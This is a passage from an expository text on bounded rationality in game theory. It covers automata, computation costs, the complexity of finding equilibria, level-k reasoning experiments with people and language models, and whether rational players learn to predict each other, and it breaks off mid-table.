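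The players can keep the threat of defection by using it at the start of the game. Rubinstein's book describes an automaton that starts by defecting, cooperates once the opponent has also defected, and returns to the start if the opponent defects again. If both players use it, they defect once and then cooperate forever. In Rubinstein's version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4. A player who always defected against this automaton would alternate between 1 and 4, averaging 2.5 instead of 3. Neither player can do as well with fewer states, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

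After the first round, however, neither automaton uses its starting state again, so a player who could change automata during the game would switch to one without that state. Rubinstein's 1986 paper requires each player's choice of automaton to remain optimal at every stage, and under that condition the players can't end up cooperating for ever. They may still defect for ever, or follow certain cycles in which one exploits the other.

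Players can also save states by watching each other instead of counting rounds. Rubinstein imagines two paratroopers, one of whom must jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second doesn't need to count, because he can watch the first and jump right after him. In equilibrium, whenever one player makes the same move in two different rounds, the other does too. So if Row and Col ever both cooperate, they never play a round in which only one of them defects.

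### Who chooses the automaton?

A two-state automaton can play tit for tat, but it can't work out that tit for tat is a good choice. In the 100-round game, there are about 10⁴²⁵ ways to fill in the table for an automaton with 99 states. We found Row's best reply without trying them all, but we used an argument about repeated states that her automaton couldn't carry out. More generally, Nachbar and Zame showed that automata can't always find best replies to each other. The players in these models therefore choose their strategies with reasoning ability they lack once the game begins.

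Rubinstein accepts that choosing an automaton can be harder than choosing a strategy in an ordinary repeated game, because the player has to consider complexity as well as payoffs. He doesn't find this strange, since people often make elaborate calculations about what to tell subordinates, allowing for their limited ability to follow instructions. This is a good defence if the player is a firm that writes a simple trading program, but it is less convincing if the player is supposed to be the limited reasoner herself.

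### Putting a price on computation

Halpern and Pass let each player choose any Turing machine, but subtract a cost from the player's payoff for the resources the machine uses, such as time, memory or random choices. In their first example, a player gets $2 for correctly saying whether a long number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. She should always work out the answer if computation is free, but decline if it costs more than $1.

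A penalty for using memory can also support cooperation, and with much simpler strategies than Neyman's. Halpern and Pass assume that players see the opponent's last move at the start of each round, so tit for tat needs no memory but counting rounds does. They multiply the payoff in round m by δᵐ, where δ is between 1/2 and 1. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting in the last of N rounds gains 2, or 2δᴺ after discounting. If using memory lowers a player's payoff by at least that much and N is more than 2, both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium. When δ is 0.9 and there are 100 rounds, a penalty of 0.0001 is more than enough. Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by giving players a counter showing how many rounds remain. If the counter changed how they played, keeping count probably takes mental effort.

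Penalising randomness can have the opposite effect and remove every equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a draw. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Now suppose that playing a fixed action reduces a player's payoff by 1 and randomising reduces it by 2.

1. If Row randomises, her expected payoff before costs is an average of what she would get from the actions she mixes. At least one of those actions does as well as the mixture, and by always playing it she saves 1. So randomising is never a best reply.
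2. The same is true of Col, so in an equilibrium both would have to play fixed actions.
3. At least one of them would then not be winning, and could win by switching to the action that beats the other's.

The argument works however small the extra penalty for randomising is. Nash's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that players can mix strategies without a penalty.

Even if coin tosses don't lower a player's payoff, a program with a time limit can't use them to produce a probability of exactly 1/3, because n tosses give only multiples of 1/2ⁿ. But it can come very close. Row could toss two coins and play rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads. After two tails she tries again, and after ten failures she plays rock. The chance of ten failures is less than one in a million, so an opponent gains almost nothing by exploiting the error.

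Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium exists if players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines and mixing between them adds no cost. The players must also have finitely many possible types, and the game's utilities and probabilities must be computable. The proof treats each machine, with its costs, as a strategy in an ordinary game, so Nash's theorem applies. It then shows that a program can generate the probabilities needed for at least one equilibrium. Assuming that mixing adds no cost is natural if, as Aumann and Brandenburger suggested, nobody really randomises and the probabilities describe what the other player expects.

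Halpern and Pass still don't count the effort of working out which machine is best. They defend this for players with enough experience to know how every machine behaves. They also sketch a model in which a player starts with a few machines she understands and can choose to think further to find more. But they point out that it is unclear which decision would be optimal if she hasn't yet worked out the relevant probabilities.

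### Deciding how to decide

If choosing an action well takes effort, so does choosing how to choose it, and so on. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tried to show that this regress does not make models of limited rationality inconsistent.

Suppose a man can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. He can see the number, so logically he has all the information he needs, but he doesn't know whether it is prime. Lipman therefore treats the value of the prize as uncertain and adds the option of testing the number. The man may not know whether his calculator can do this, so Lipman adds that uncertainty too, and ways to resolve it, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each new option brings new uncertainty in this way, which leads to more options.

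Lipman asked whether this process ever reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the man's uncertainty about the options in it. In general, it doesn't reach one after any finite number of steps, or even after all the finite steps. The man could plan to do one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on, and this plan belongs to no finite level. But if the process continues beyond the finite levels, as it does in Heifetz and Samet's work on knowledge, it eventually reaches a fixed point, because Lipman limits how much a single computation can reveal. Without such a limit, there would be a computation for every set of states, and so always more options than states.

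The theorist, not the man, goes through these levels, to make sure that the model leaves nothing out. In the complete model, the man picks the option that seems best to him. Lipman concludes that a theorist can consistently assume that an agent with limited rationality chooses the best way to decide.

But "best" here means best according to the man's perceptions, which may be badly wrong. Lipman takes these perceptions as given, and his proof doesn't show how to construct the final set of options. His argument therefore doesn't justify assuming that Neyman's players find the automaton that is actually best. It also doesn't help Row predict Col unless she already knows how Col's options look to him.

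### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but players may not be able to find one in a reasonable time. In 2005 and 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then showed that this is true even for games with only two players.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Imagine a huge network of one-way roads in which every junction has at most one road in and one road out. A route that begins at one junction must end at another. We could find the end by following the route, but if each junction has a label of 100 binary digits, the route could have about 10³⁰ steps. "PPAD-complete" means that the problem belongs to this class and is as hard as any problem in it. A method that quickly found an equilibrium in every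 game could therefore quickly find the end of every such route.

This result concerns the hardest games, and in many others an equilibrium is easy to find. For example, fast methods exist for two-player zero-sum games such as the train chase. A proposed equilibrium is also easy to check, because each player only has to see whether another action would give her a higher expected utility. Limited players might therefore stay in an equilibrium that somebody announced or that they reached through experience. But in a large game, we can't assume that they would find one by reasoning.

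Finding an equilibrium is easier if players accept a small error. Halpern and Pass cite a 2003 proof by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta that every finite game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player randomizes over only a few actions. In a two-player game with n actions each, a program can search all such mixtures in roughly n^(log n) steps, far fewer than 2ⁿ.

The evidence that no method is much faster has weakened. In 2015, Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein showed that finding an approximate equilibrium with close to the highest total payoff takes about this long if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, meaning that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so their result no longer shows that the task is hard.

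A 2016 result by the computer scientist Aviad Rubinstein covers the easier task of finding any approximate equilibrium. It assumes instead that finding the end of a route in the road network takes nearly exponential time. Because we can translate the road problem into 3-SAT, a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would refute this assumption too, but one only slightly faster than exponential would not. The proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete uses neither assumption, so it would hold even if both were false.

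### Predicting an opponent that repeats itself

A player may need exponentially more memory than an opponent to predict her moves. Neyman describes a result by Elchanan Ben-Porath about automata that play matching pennies forever. Row can choose a sequence of n heads and tails at random and keep repeating it, which takes n states. If n is large and Col has more than about 2ⁿ states, he can work out how Row's automaton behaves and eventually win almost every round. But if the size of his automaton grows more slowly than exponentially with hers, his advantage shrinks to zero as n increases. So an opponent with twice as much memory, or even a thousand times as much, may be little better at predicting her.

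Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, study AI agents that each commit to a repeating series of actions that isn't chosen at random. The length of an agent's series represents its computing power, and at first each agent has to use its full length. In their version of matching pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

Suppose Row repeats "heads, tails" and Col repeats "heads, tails, tails". Over six rounds, each of Row's coins meets each of Col's exactly once. Row wins half the rounds but could win two thirds by always laying tails, a gain of 1/6. With lengths n and n + 1, the agents can choose series for which the possible gain from changing series approaches zero as n grows. But if both series have the same length, each coin always meets the same opposing coin. An agent that wins no more than half the rounds could then change its series to win all of them, however long the series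 are. If agents may also use less than their full length, one of them can always gain at least 1/3.

Li and Deng proved more generally that two agents with growing and nearly equal power can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game only if their lengths stay different. They relate this to the no-trade theorem from economics, which says that rational people with the same prior beliefs should not trade on private information, since an offer to trade reveals what the other side knows. Li and Deng treat a failure to reach equilibrium as a form of trade, because the agents would keep adjusting their strategies.

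"Trade" is a loose term here, since nobody in the model buys or sells anything. The agents also commit to their series at the start, so the model doesn't show them adjusting. The result also depends on the ban on random choices. If both agents filled in their series by tossing fair coins beforehand, each would expect to win half the rounds whatever the other did, so they would be in equilibrium even with identical computing power.

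## How many steps ahead do people and language models reason about others?

Level-k reasoning, which Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel introduced in the mid-1990s, describes players who can follow a chain of best replies for only a few steps. A level-0 player chooses at random or picks whatever stands out, without thinking about the other players. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on.

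### Guessing two thirds of the average

The standard test is a guessing game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. If level-0 players choose at random, their guesses average 50.

| Level | Average the player expects | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 on average |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |

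In equilibrium, everybody guesses 0. The average can't be above 100, so a guess above 66.7 never does better than 66.7. If all the players rule out such guesses and expect the others to do the same, they should also rule out everything above 44.4, then above 29.6, and so on until only 0 is left. Players at higher levels guess closer to 0 but never reach it.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play for a prize of about $13. In the first round of the two-thirds game, 67 people averaged 36.7, and nobody guessed 0. When the target was half the average, another 48 people averaged 27.1, so players were responding to the rules. In both versions, almost half the guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth fitted level 3 or higher. The best guess in the two-thirds game would have been about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to the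 equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. In one group, the median guess fell from 35 to 3. This need not mean that players reasoned more deeply, because they could now start from the previous round's average. Counted from that average, the most common depth was still two steps. Nagel found that a simpler rule explained the changes better: players moved their guesses in whichever direction would have helped them in the round before.

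### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-3 player in this theory thinks that everybody else is at level 2, which is an odd thing to believe about a room full of strangers. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player expect a mixture of all the levels below her own. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. The share of players at level k is τ/k times the share at the level below, so high levels are rare. Camerer and colleagues chose this distribution because each further step puts more strain on working memory.

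If τ is 1.5, then 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at higher levels. A level-2 player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her, which are 40% level 0 and 60% level 1. In the guessing game, she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player guesses 23.9, and even the highest levels stay above 22 because they allow for the people who guess at random. The average guess is 33.5, not far from what Nagel observed.

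The model also makes predictions in games where equilibrium alone doesn't determine the outcome. Suppose each hunter gets 1 from hunting deer if everyone joins in, 0 if anyone else drops out, and 0.4 from taking hares. Everyone hunting deer is an equilibrium, and so is everyone taking hares. A level-1 hunter with one partner expects the partner to join in with probability 1/2, so she hunts deer. With two partners, she expects both to join in with probability 1/4, so she takes hares. Higher levels do the same as level 1. In experiments, larger groups are more likely to settle on the safe choice.

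Across 24 sets of data from guessing games, the estimates of τ average 1.6, but they range from 0 to 4.9. The estimate is 3.7 for game theorists, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 1.0 for a group of chief executives. In 60 games of other kinds the median is 1.55, and Camerer and colleagues suggest using 1.5 to predict new games. But τ also depends on the game. When the target was more than the average, so that players should have guessed high, the estimates fell almost to zero.

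### Experiments that separate the levels

A single guess is weak evidence of how somebody reasoned, since a person who picks 22 at random looks like a level-2 player. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) therefore had people play 16 games with different limits and targets. Suppose Row may guess from 100 to 500 and tries to hit 0.7 times Col's guess, while Col may guess from 300 to 900 and tries to hit 1.3 times Row's. If level-0 players guess the middle of their range on average, Row guesses 420 at level 1, 273 at level 2 and 382 at level 3. Her equilibrium guess is 210. Over 16 such games, each way of reasoning produces a different pattern of guesses.

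Costa-Gomes and Crawford found that most people understood the games and tried to maximise their payoffs, but that many had simplified models of the other player. Level-k reasoning explained the predictable part of their departures from equilibrium. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, a later paper that uses the same games, estimates that these people reasoned just under two steps ahead on average.

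Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed *The 11-20 Money Request Game* to make level-k reasoning as easy as possible. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 shekels and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious choice for a level-0 player is 20, and players at each higher level ask for one shekel less.

In the only equilibrium, players randomise. Asking for 20 gets 20 for certain, so asking for 19 must also be worth 20 on average. This requires 19 + 20 × (the probability that the other player asks for 20) = 20, so that probability is 5%. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. Half the requests should therefore be for 16 or less, which would look like four or more steps of reasoning, but almost all of Arad and Rubinstein's subjects showed at most three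 steps.

*General Social Agents* (2025) describes two variants of the game. In one, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive. In the other, every request below 20 pays 17, so a player who reasons one step further and asks for 18 instead of 19 gives up no money. According to Arad and Rubinstein, neither change made people reason more deeply.

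### Do people stop because they can't go further?

A person who asks for 18 may be unable to think of asking for 17, or she may have thought of it and decided that her opponent hadn't reasoned that far.

Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, separated these explanations by treating depth as a choice. In their model, a player takes another step if she expects it to be worth the mental effort. She may understand more steps than she uses, because her choice also depends on how far she thinks her opponent has reasoned. In their experiments with a version of the 11–20 game, people chose lower numbers when the bonus was larger and when they had reason to think their opponents were more sophisticated. If a player moves from 18 to 16 when she gets a new opponent, she was already able to reason as far as 16 when she chose 18.

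Other experiments suggest the same, including the centipede games in which students stopped immediately more often against chess players. Barak and Costa-Gomes found in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) that people also guess lower numbers in the guessing game against language models than against other people. Camerer and colleagues' estimate of τ roughly doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4, although only 14 people played for the higher prize.

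Low expectations of others can't be the whole explanation, though. When only two people play the guessing game, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. Camerer and colleagues tried this with 24 community college students, whose guesses averaged 54, about what random guessing would give. Caltech students averaged 22. Choosing 0 doesn't require predicting the opponent, so many of the students must have failed to understand the game itself.

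### Nested models for artificial agents

People stop reasoning without being told to, but the designer of an artificial agent has to decide where its reasoning stops. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi, 2005) introduced interactive POMDPs for this purpose. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a single agent that can't see the full state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions for their long-term value. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to models of the other agents.

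For example, Row faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. She can listen for growls before she opens one. Col faces the same doors, and whenever either of them opens one, the tiger may switch doors. Row may also hear a creak when Col opens a door.

- At level 0, Row has beliefs only about the tiger and treats anything Col does as noise.
- At level 1, she also has beliefs about what a level-0 Col believes. After each round, she works out what he may have heard, how he would have changed his mind, and which door he would now open.
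- At level 2, she does the same for a level-1 Col, who is working out what a level-0 Row believes.

The nesting has to stop because Row must solve the decision problem inside each model before she can solve her own. Without a limit she would never finish, just as Holmes and Moriarty never finish simulating each other. Even limited nesting takes a lot of computation. With ten models at every level and three levels, Row must solve roughly 10³ = 1,000 single-agent problems.

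### Putting a price on each step

Interactive POMDPs and level-k models both stop at a depth that somebody chose in advance. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, instead let the reasoning fade out as the player runs short of resources. A player starts with default probabilities p(a) for her actions and pays a cost for moving away from them. The probabilities that give her the best balance of utility U(a) and cost are

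f(a) = p(a) · e^(βU(a)) / Z,

where Z makes them add up to 1. The number β measures her resources. If it is 0, she keeps her defaults, and if it is very large, she almost always makes the best reply.

Evans and Prokopenko apply this rule to every step of a player's reasoning about the others, but multiply β by a number γ between 0 and 1 at each further step. Suppose a player chooses between actions worth 1 and 0, starts with even odds, and has β = 3 and γ = 0.5. She picks the better action with probability 95%. She expects an opponent facing the same choice to pick it with probability 82%, and she expects the opponent he imagines to pick it with probability 68%. After a few more steps the probabilities are close to 50%, so further reasoning adds almost no information.

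A low β means that players make mistakes, and a γ below 1 means that they expect others to make more mistakes than they do themselves. If γ is 1 and β grows without limit, play approaches equilibrium. β and γ describe the limits on players' reasoning but don't explain where those limits come from, so researchers have to estimate both numbers from behaviour.

### Measuring language models

Early language models did badly at these games. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) put GPT-4's depth at 0.25 steps when the researchers just asked for its guess, compared with 0.87 for students playing a similar game in a laboratory. Special prompting raised GPT-4's depth to 1.89. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) later tested several models on Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 16 games. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, took about three steps, one more than people.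 These scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

The usual games are also flawed as tests, because models have probably read about them and because in many of them different levels lead to the same action. When Holmes chooses a station, for example, he makes the same choice at levels 1 and 5, because the chain of best replies repeats. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore introduces games in which the first ten or so levels all lead to different actions. In its version of the 11–20 game, players ask for 50 to 70 and get the largest bonus for asking for exactly two less than the other player, so the familiar answer is wrong. In another game, five players sit in a ring, and the best replies run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't continue the series by subtracting the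 same number each time.

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B) against opponents from level 0 to level 9. In some trials the prompt described the opponent's level, and in others the model had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models. The second column uses results against the most predictable opponents.

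| Game | Prompt describes the opponent's level | Model infers the level from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Changed 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by making demands | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every row of the first column. It usually worked out each best reply correctly but stopped one step too early. The other three models could follow most of the ten steps, far more than people do in experiments. They had more trouble recognising the opponent's level. In the auction, they usually missed it by only one, but in the game of demands they were far off. Against level-0 opponents, the models often predicted the opponent's move correctly and then reasoned several steps too far.

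### Do language models adjust to their opponents?

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 models the two-thirds guessing game and told them they were playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AIs, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Both guesses are sensible, since 20 would have been a good guess in Nagel's experiment and 0 is right against opponents who know the equilibrium. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5, which typically guessed 50 against everybody.

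Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned that people guess around 30 in this game and that a computer would probably give the textbook answer. The further drop when opponents were "like you" was small, from an average of 5.4 to 3.7. The results do show that a model's guess depends on whom it expects to play against, so one number can't describe how many steps ahead it reasons.

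In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether players adapted during repeated play without the easy clue of a label in the prompt. People and models played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three kinds of computer opponent, which reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three, and did better as the opponents became more sophisticated. The researchers estimated from its choices that it usually reasoned one level above its opponent, which is the right depth. People did this reliably only against level 0. DeepSeek's scores fell sharply against the higher-level opponents.

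The comparison is a little unfair to people, who had three seconds for each choice and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models had the whole record in their prompts. The models' data date from August to October 2025, so the results don't cover GPT-5's successors.

In a second game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, while a computer employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 shirked 95% of the time and earned 0.37 points a round. When prompted to predict the employer's choice first, it earned 0.56, about the same as people. So a model may score low only because it wasn't prompted to reason about its opponent.

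Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that language models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game and don't adapt at all. In one of Teo's games, four players decide over ten rounds how much to pay into a shared pot. People give about half their money at first, then less as they see others hold back. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and didn't drop even in a round announced as the last. But Teo tested only Qwen 2.5 models with at most 32 billion parameters, and cites a benchmark of 25 models by Affonso (2026) in which cooperation did collapse in the last round. The claim may hold for small, older models, but GPT-5's play in rock-paper-scissors contradicts it as a general rule.

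People still have an advantage in some games. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides troops among several battlefields and wins those where they send more troops than their opponent. The game has no obvious starting point and no single best plan, so players have to guess how a whole population of opponents will spread their troops. In the tournaments that *Not Yet* (2026) describes, people's strategies beat those of language models, many of which followed simple, stereotyped patterns.

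### What happens when two equals meet?

Suppose Row and Col are both level-2 players in the 11–20 game. Each expects the other to ask for 19, so each asks for 18. Both are wrong, so neither gets the bonus. If each found out that the other was at level 2, both would ask for 17 and be wrong again. A level-k player is right about an opponent's depth only if the opponent is exactly one level below, so two players can never both be right about each other. The cognitive hierarchy model has the same defect, because each player gives zero probability to meeting anyone at her own level or above.

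The mistake is harmless if further steps of reasoning no longer change the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, every level from 1 up defects, so two level-2 players predict each other's actions correctly, although they are wrong about each other's reasoning. In most of this section's games, the mistake affects what players do, and a deeper reasoner can exploit it. For example, a level-3 player who asks for 17 against a level-2 player gets 37.

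Camerer and colleagues reply that real people have this defect. Psychologists have found that people overestimate their skill relative to others in many areas, and players who have reached the limit of their own reasoning may not realise that others have reasoned as far. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) tested this assumption and found that players underestimate others in some games. This is a good defence of a theory meant to predict people's behaviour, but it isn't a reason to design agents that make the same mistake.

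In a large population, wrongly assuming that nobody else reasons at your level or above may also do players little harm. With τ at 1.5, the best guess in the two-thirds game is 22.3. A level-3 player guesses 23.9 and a level-4 player 22.8, because few of the people they face are at their level or above. A pure level-k player does worse the further she reasons, and guesses 4.4 at level 6.

Players with wrong beliefs can come close to equilibrium as a group. Suppose a market has room for 30% of potential entrants, and firms want to enter only if there is room. Level-0 firms choose at random, so half of them enter. Level-1 firms expect half of all firms to enter, so they stay out. Level-2 firms expect too few lower-level firms to enter to fill the market, so they enter, and all higher levels stay out. With τ at 1.5, 36% of firms enter. The deeper reasoners partly correct the mistakes of the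 shallower ones, though every firm ignores others at its own level.

Neither point helps two equals who face only each other. We could let players recognise their equals. A level-1 player in the guessing game might know that 60% of the players at levels 0 and 1 are at level 1, like her. Her guess x then has to satisfy x = ⅔(0.4 × 50 + 0.6x), which gives x = 22.2 instead of 33.3. She is now right about the other level-1 players, but only because we solved for a fixed point, which is the circular calculation that step-by-step reasoning was meant to replace. Camerer and colleagues tested a version of this on five data sets, and it fitted people's choices less well than the model without it.

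An agent can also allow for opponents it can't model. Alon and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, add an anomaly detector to agents that use nested models, so an agent can notice that its predictions have failed without working out what the opponent is thinking. If the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit any of the shallower reasoners the agent has considered, the agent stops relying on those models and switches to a policy meant to deter exploitation.

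## Can rational players learn to predict each other?

Nagel's guessers moved towards the equilibrium as they saw the results of each round, so perhaps players who start with wrong beliefs about each other can correct them through experience. To study this, game theorists usually suppose that the same players repeat a game for ever. Row can't read Col's program and sees only his past moves. She starts with a prior, a probability for each strategy he might be using, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round. She always makes the best reply to her current beliefs, giving less weight to payoffs in later rounds. A strategy is a plan for the whole repeated game, so it includes how Col will respond to whatever he learns about her.

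### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players learn to predict each other accurately in the long run if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

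To see why a tiny probability is enough, suppose Col's strategy never randomises and Row starts by giving it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Whenever Col makes a move that Row thought had a probability of 1/2 or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability she gives his true strategy, under which the move was certain. Ten doublings would take that probability above 1, so this can happen at most nine times, however long the game lasts. If Col does randomise, Row learns the probabilities of his moves, but not which move he will make each time.

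The survey article *Belief Learning* adds two qualifications. A repeated game can have many more equilibria than a single round, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players will approach. Players also learn only about moves that somebody makes. If Row wrongly thinks Col would punish a defection, she may cooperate for ever and never find out that he wouldn't.

### Prisoners who never forgive

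*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) restates an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which the condition holds. Two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each thinks the other uses a grim trigger, a strategy that defects forever once either player has defected. Grim triggers differ only in when they defect unprovoked, which may be in any round or never. Each player assigns every one of them a positive probability.

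Once somebody has defected, Row expects Col to defect in every later round, so she should do the same. Until then, she only has to decide when to defect first. Whatever she decides, her strategy is a grim trigger, so Col has given it a positive probability. Row has likewise given his strategy a positive probability, so both priors contain a grain of truth.

Suppose each player thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the other will never defect first, a 1/4 chance that the other will first defect in round 1, a 1/8 chance that it will be in round 2, and so on. With the payoffs used earlier, and each round counting 90% as much as the one before, each player does best to cooperate for as long as the other does, so they cooperate for ever. Each player's estimate of the chance that the other will defect in the next round falls from 1/4 at the start to 1/6 after one round of cooperation, and is below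 1/1,000 by the tenth round. If each round counts only half as much as the one before, both players defect at once and for ever, and again they predict each other correctly.

These beliefs leave out many strategies, including forgiving ones such as tit for tat. A more cautious player would allow for many more.

### A best reply that nobody expected

No prior allows Row to learn to predict every possible strategy. For any forecasting method she uses, Col has a strategy that plays heads whenever she gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise. Her forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. This diagonal argument applies even to uncomputable forecasting methods, because a strategy here can be any rule that links past moves to the next one. Row therefore has to concentrate on a limited set of strategies, and it is difficult to find sets that include the players'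 own best replies.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows how rational players can fail to learn to predict each other in matching pennies. Each player thinks the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin in every round. Suppose Row gives these strategies probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. She expects heads with probability 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so she plays heads first. If Col also plays heads, she expects heads next with probability 0.86. If he plays tails, she expects tails next with probability 0.83. Her best reply is therefore to play heads once and then keep playing whatever Col played in the first round.

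That strategy is not one of the three that Col thinks possible. His beliefs are similar to Row's, and his best reply to them is to keep laying the opposite of her first coin, which she doesn't think possible either. Suppose both lay heads in the first round. From then on, Row lays heads, Col lays tails, and he wins every time. His heads in the first round ruled out "always tails" and his tails in the second ruled out "always heads", so Row is certain that he is tossing the coin. Even a thousand tails in a row wouldn't change her mind, and since she thinks he is tossing a coin, she sees no reason to change what she does.

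Both players would predict correctly if both tossed coins. But tossing a coin in every round is a best reply only if a player assigns zero probability to her opponent using either of the other two strategies. In that case, her beliefs were already in equilibrium before the game began.

Adding more strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply also becomes more complicated. For example, if each player thinks the other's strategy depends only on the last k rounds, her own best reply has to depend on more than the last k rounds.

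### Nachbar's conditions

Nachbar published a general version of this result in 1997 and extended it in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005). Suppose each player has a set of strategies that the other thinks possible. Nachbar considered these conditions:

- *Learnability*: if both players use strategies from these sets, they learn to predict each other.
- *Caution and symmetry*: if a strategy is in one player's set, simple variants of it are in both sets. One such variant lays tails wherever the original lays heads.
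- *Purity*: if a set contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains a strategy that roughly resembles it but never randomises.
- *Consistency*: each player's set contains a best reply to that player's own beliefs.

He proved that in many repeated games no beliefs meet all of these conditions.

In matching pennies, the proof starts with any strategy in Row's set that never randomises. By caution and symmetry, Col's set contains a strategy that always plays the side that beats it. In a 2003 draft of the paper, Nachbar called this the strategy's "evil twin". Against the evil twin, Row would lose every round, but by learnability she would come to predict its moves and see that she should play differently. Her strategy therefore can't be a best reply to her beliefs.

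A randomised strategy in Row's set can't be a best reply either. If it were, every pure strategy it might select would also be a best reply, including the one that, by purity, is in her set. So Row's set contains no best reply, which contradicts consistency.

The theorem covers matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however patient the players are. If the players are impatient enough, it covers every game in which neither player has an action that is a best reply to everything the other might do. It doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is such an action, so it doesn't conflict with the grim-trigger example. It also holds if players accept replies slightly worse than the best, provided the loss is small enough.

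Nachbar left open the possibility that rational players can learn to predict each other. But caution alone can't explain their success, because their priors must already exclude some simple strategies that a cautious player would allow for. He also concluded that a strong version of the principle "whatever is optimal for me I should believe ..." leads to a contradiction, although the principle sounds like a reasonable requirement of rationality.

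Norman (2022) argues that play can approach equilibrium if players can learn to predict optimal play, even if they can't predict every strategy they think possible. Under this weaker learnability requirement, consistent beliefs exist in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players want to match each other's choices. An evil twin makes less sense in a coordination game because it also hurts the player who uses it.

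### Prizes of unknown value

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that finding better beliefs would not solve the problem for players who don't know each other's payoffs exactly.

Row and Col play matching pennies once a day, and the loser buys the winner a prize that depends on how the coins fell.

| | Col lays heads | Col lays tails |
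|---|---|---|
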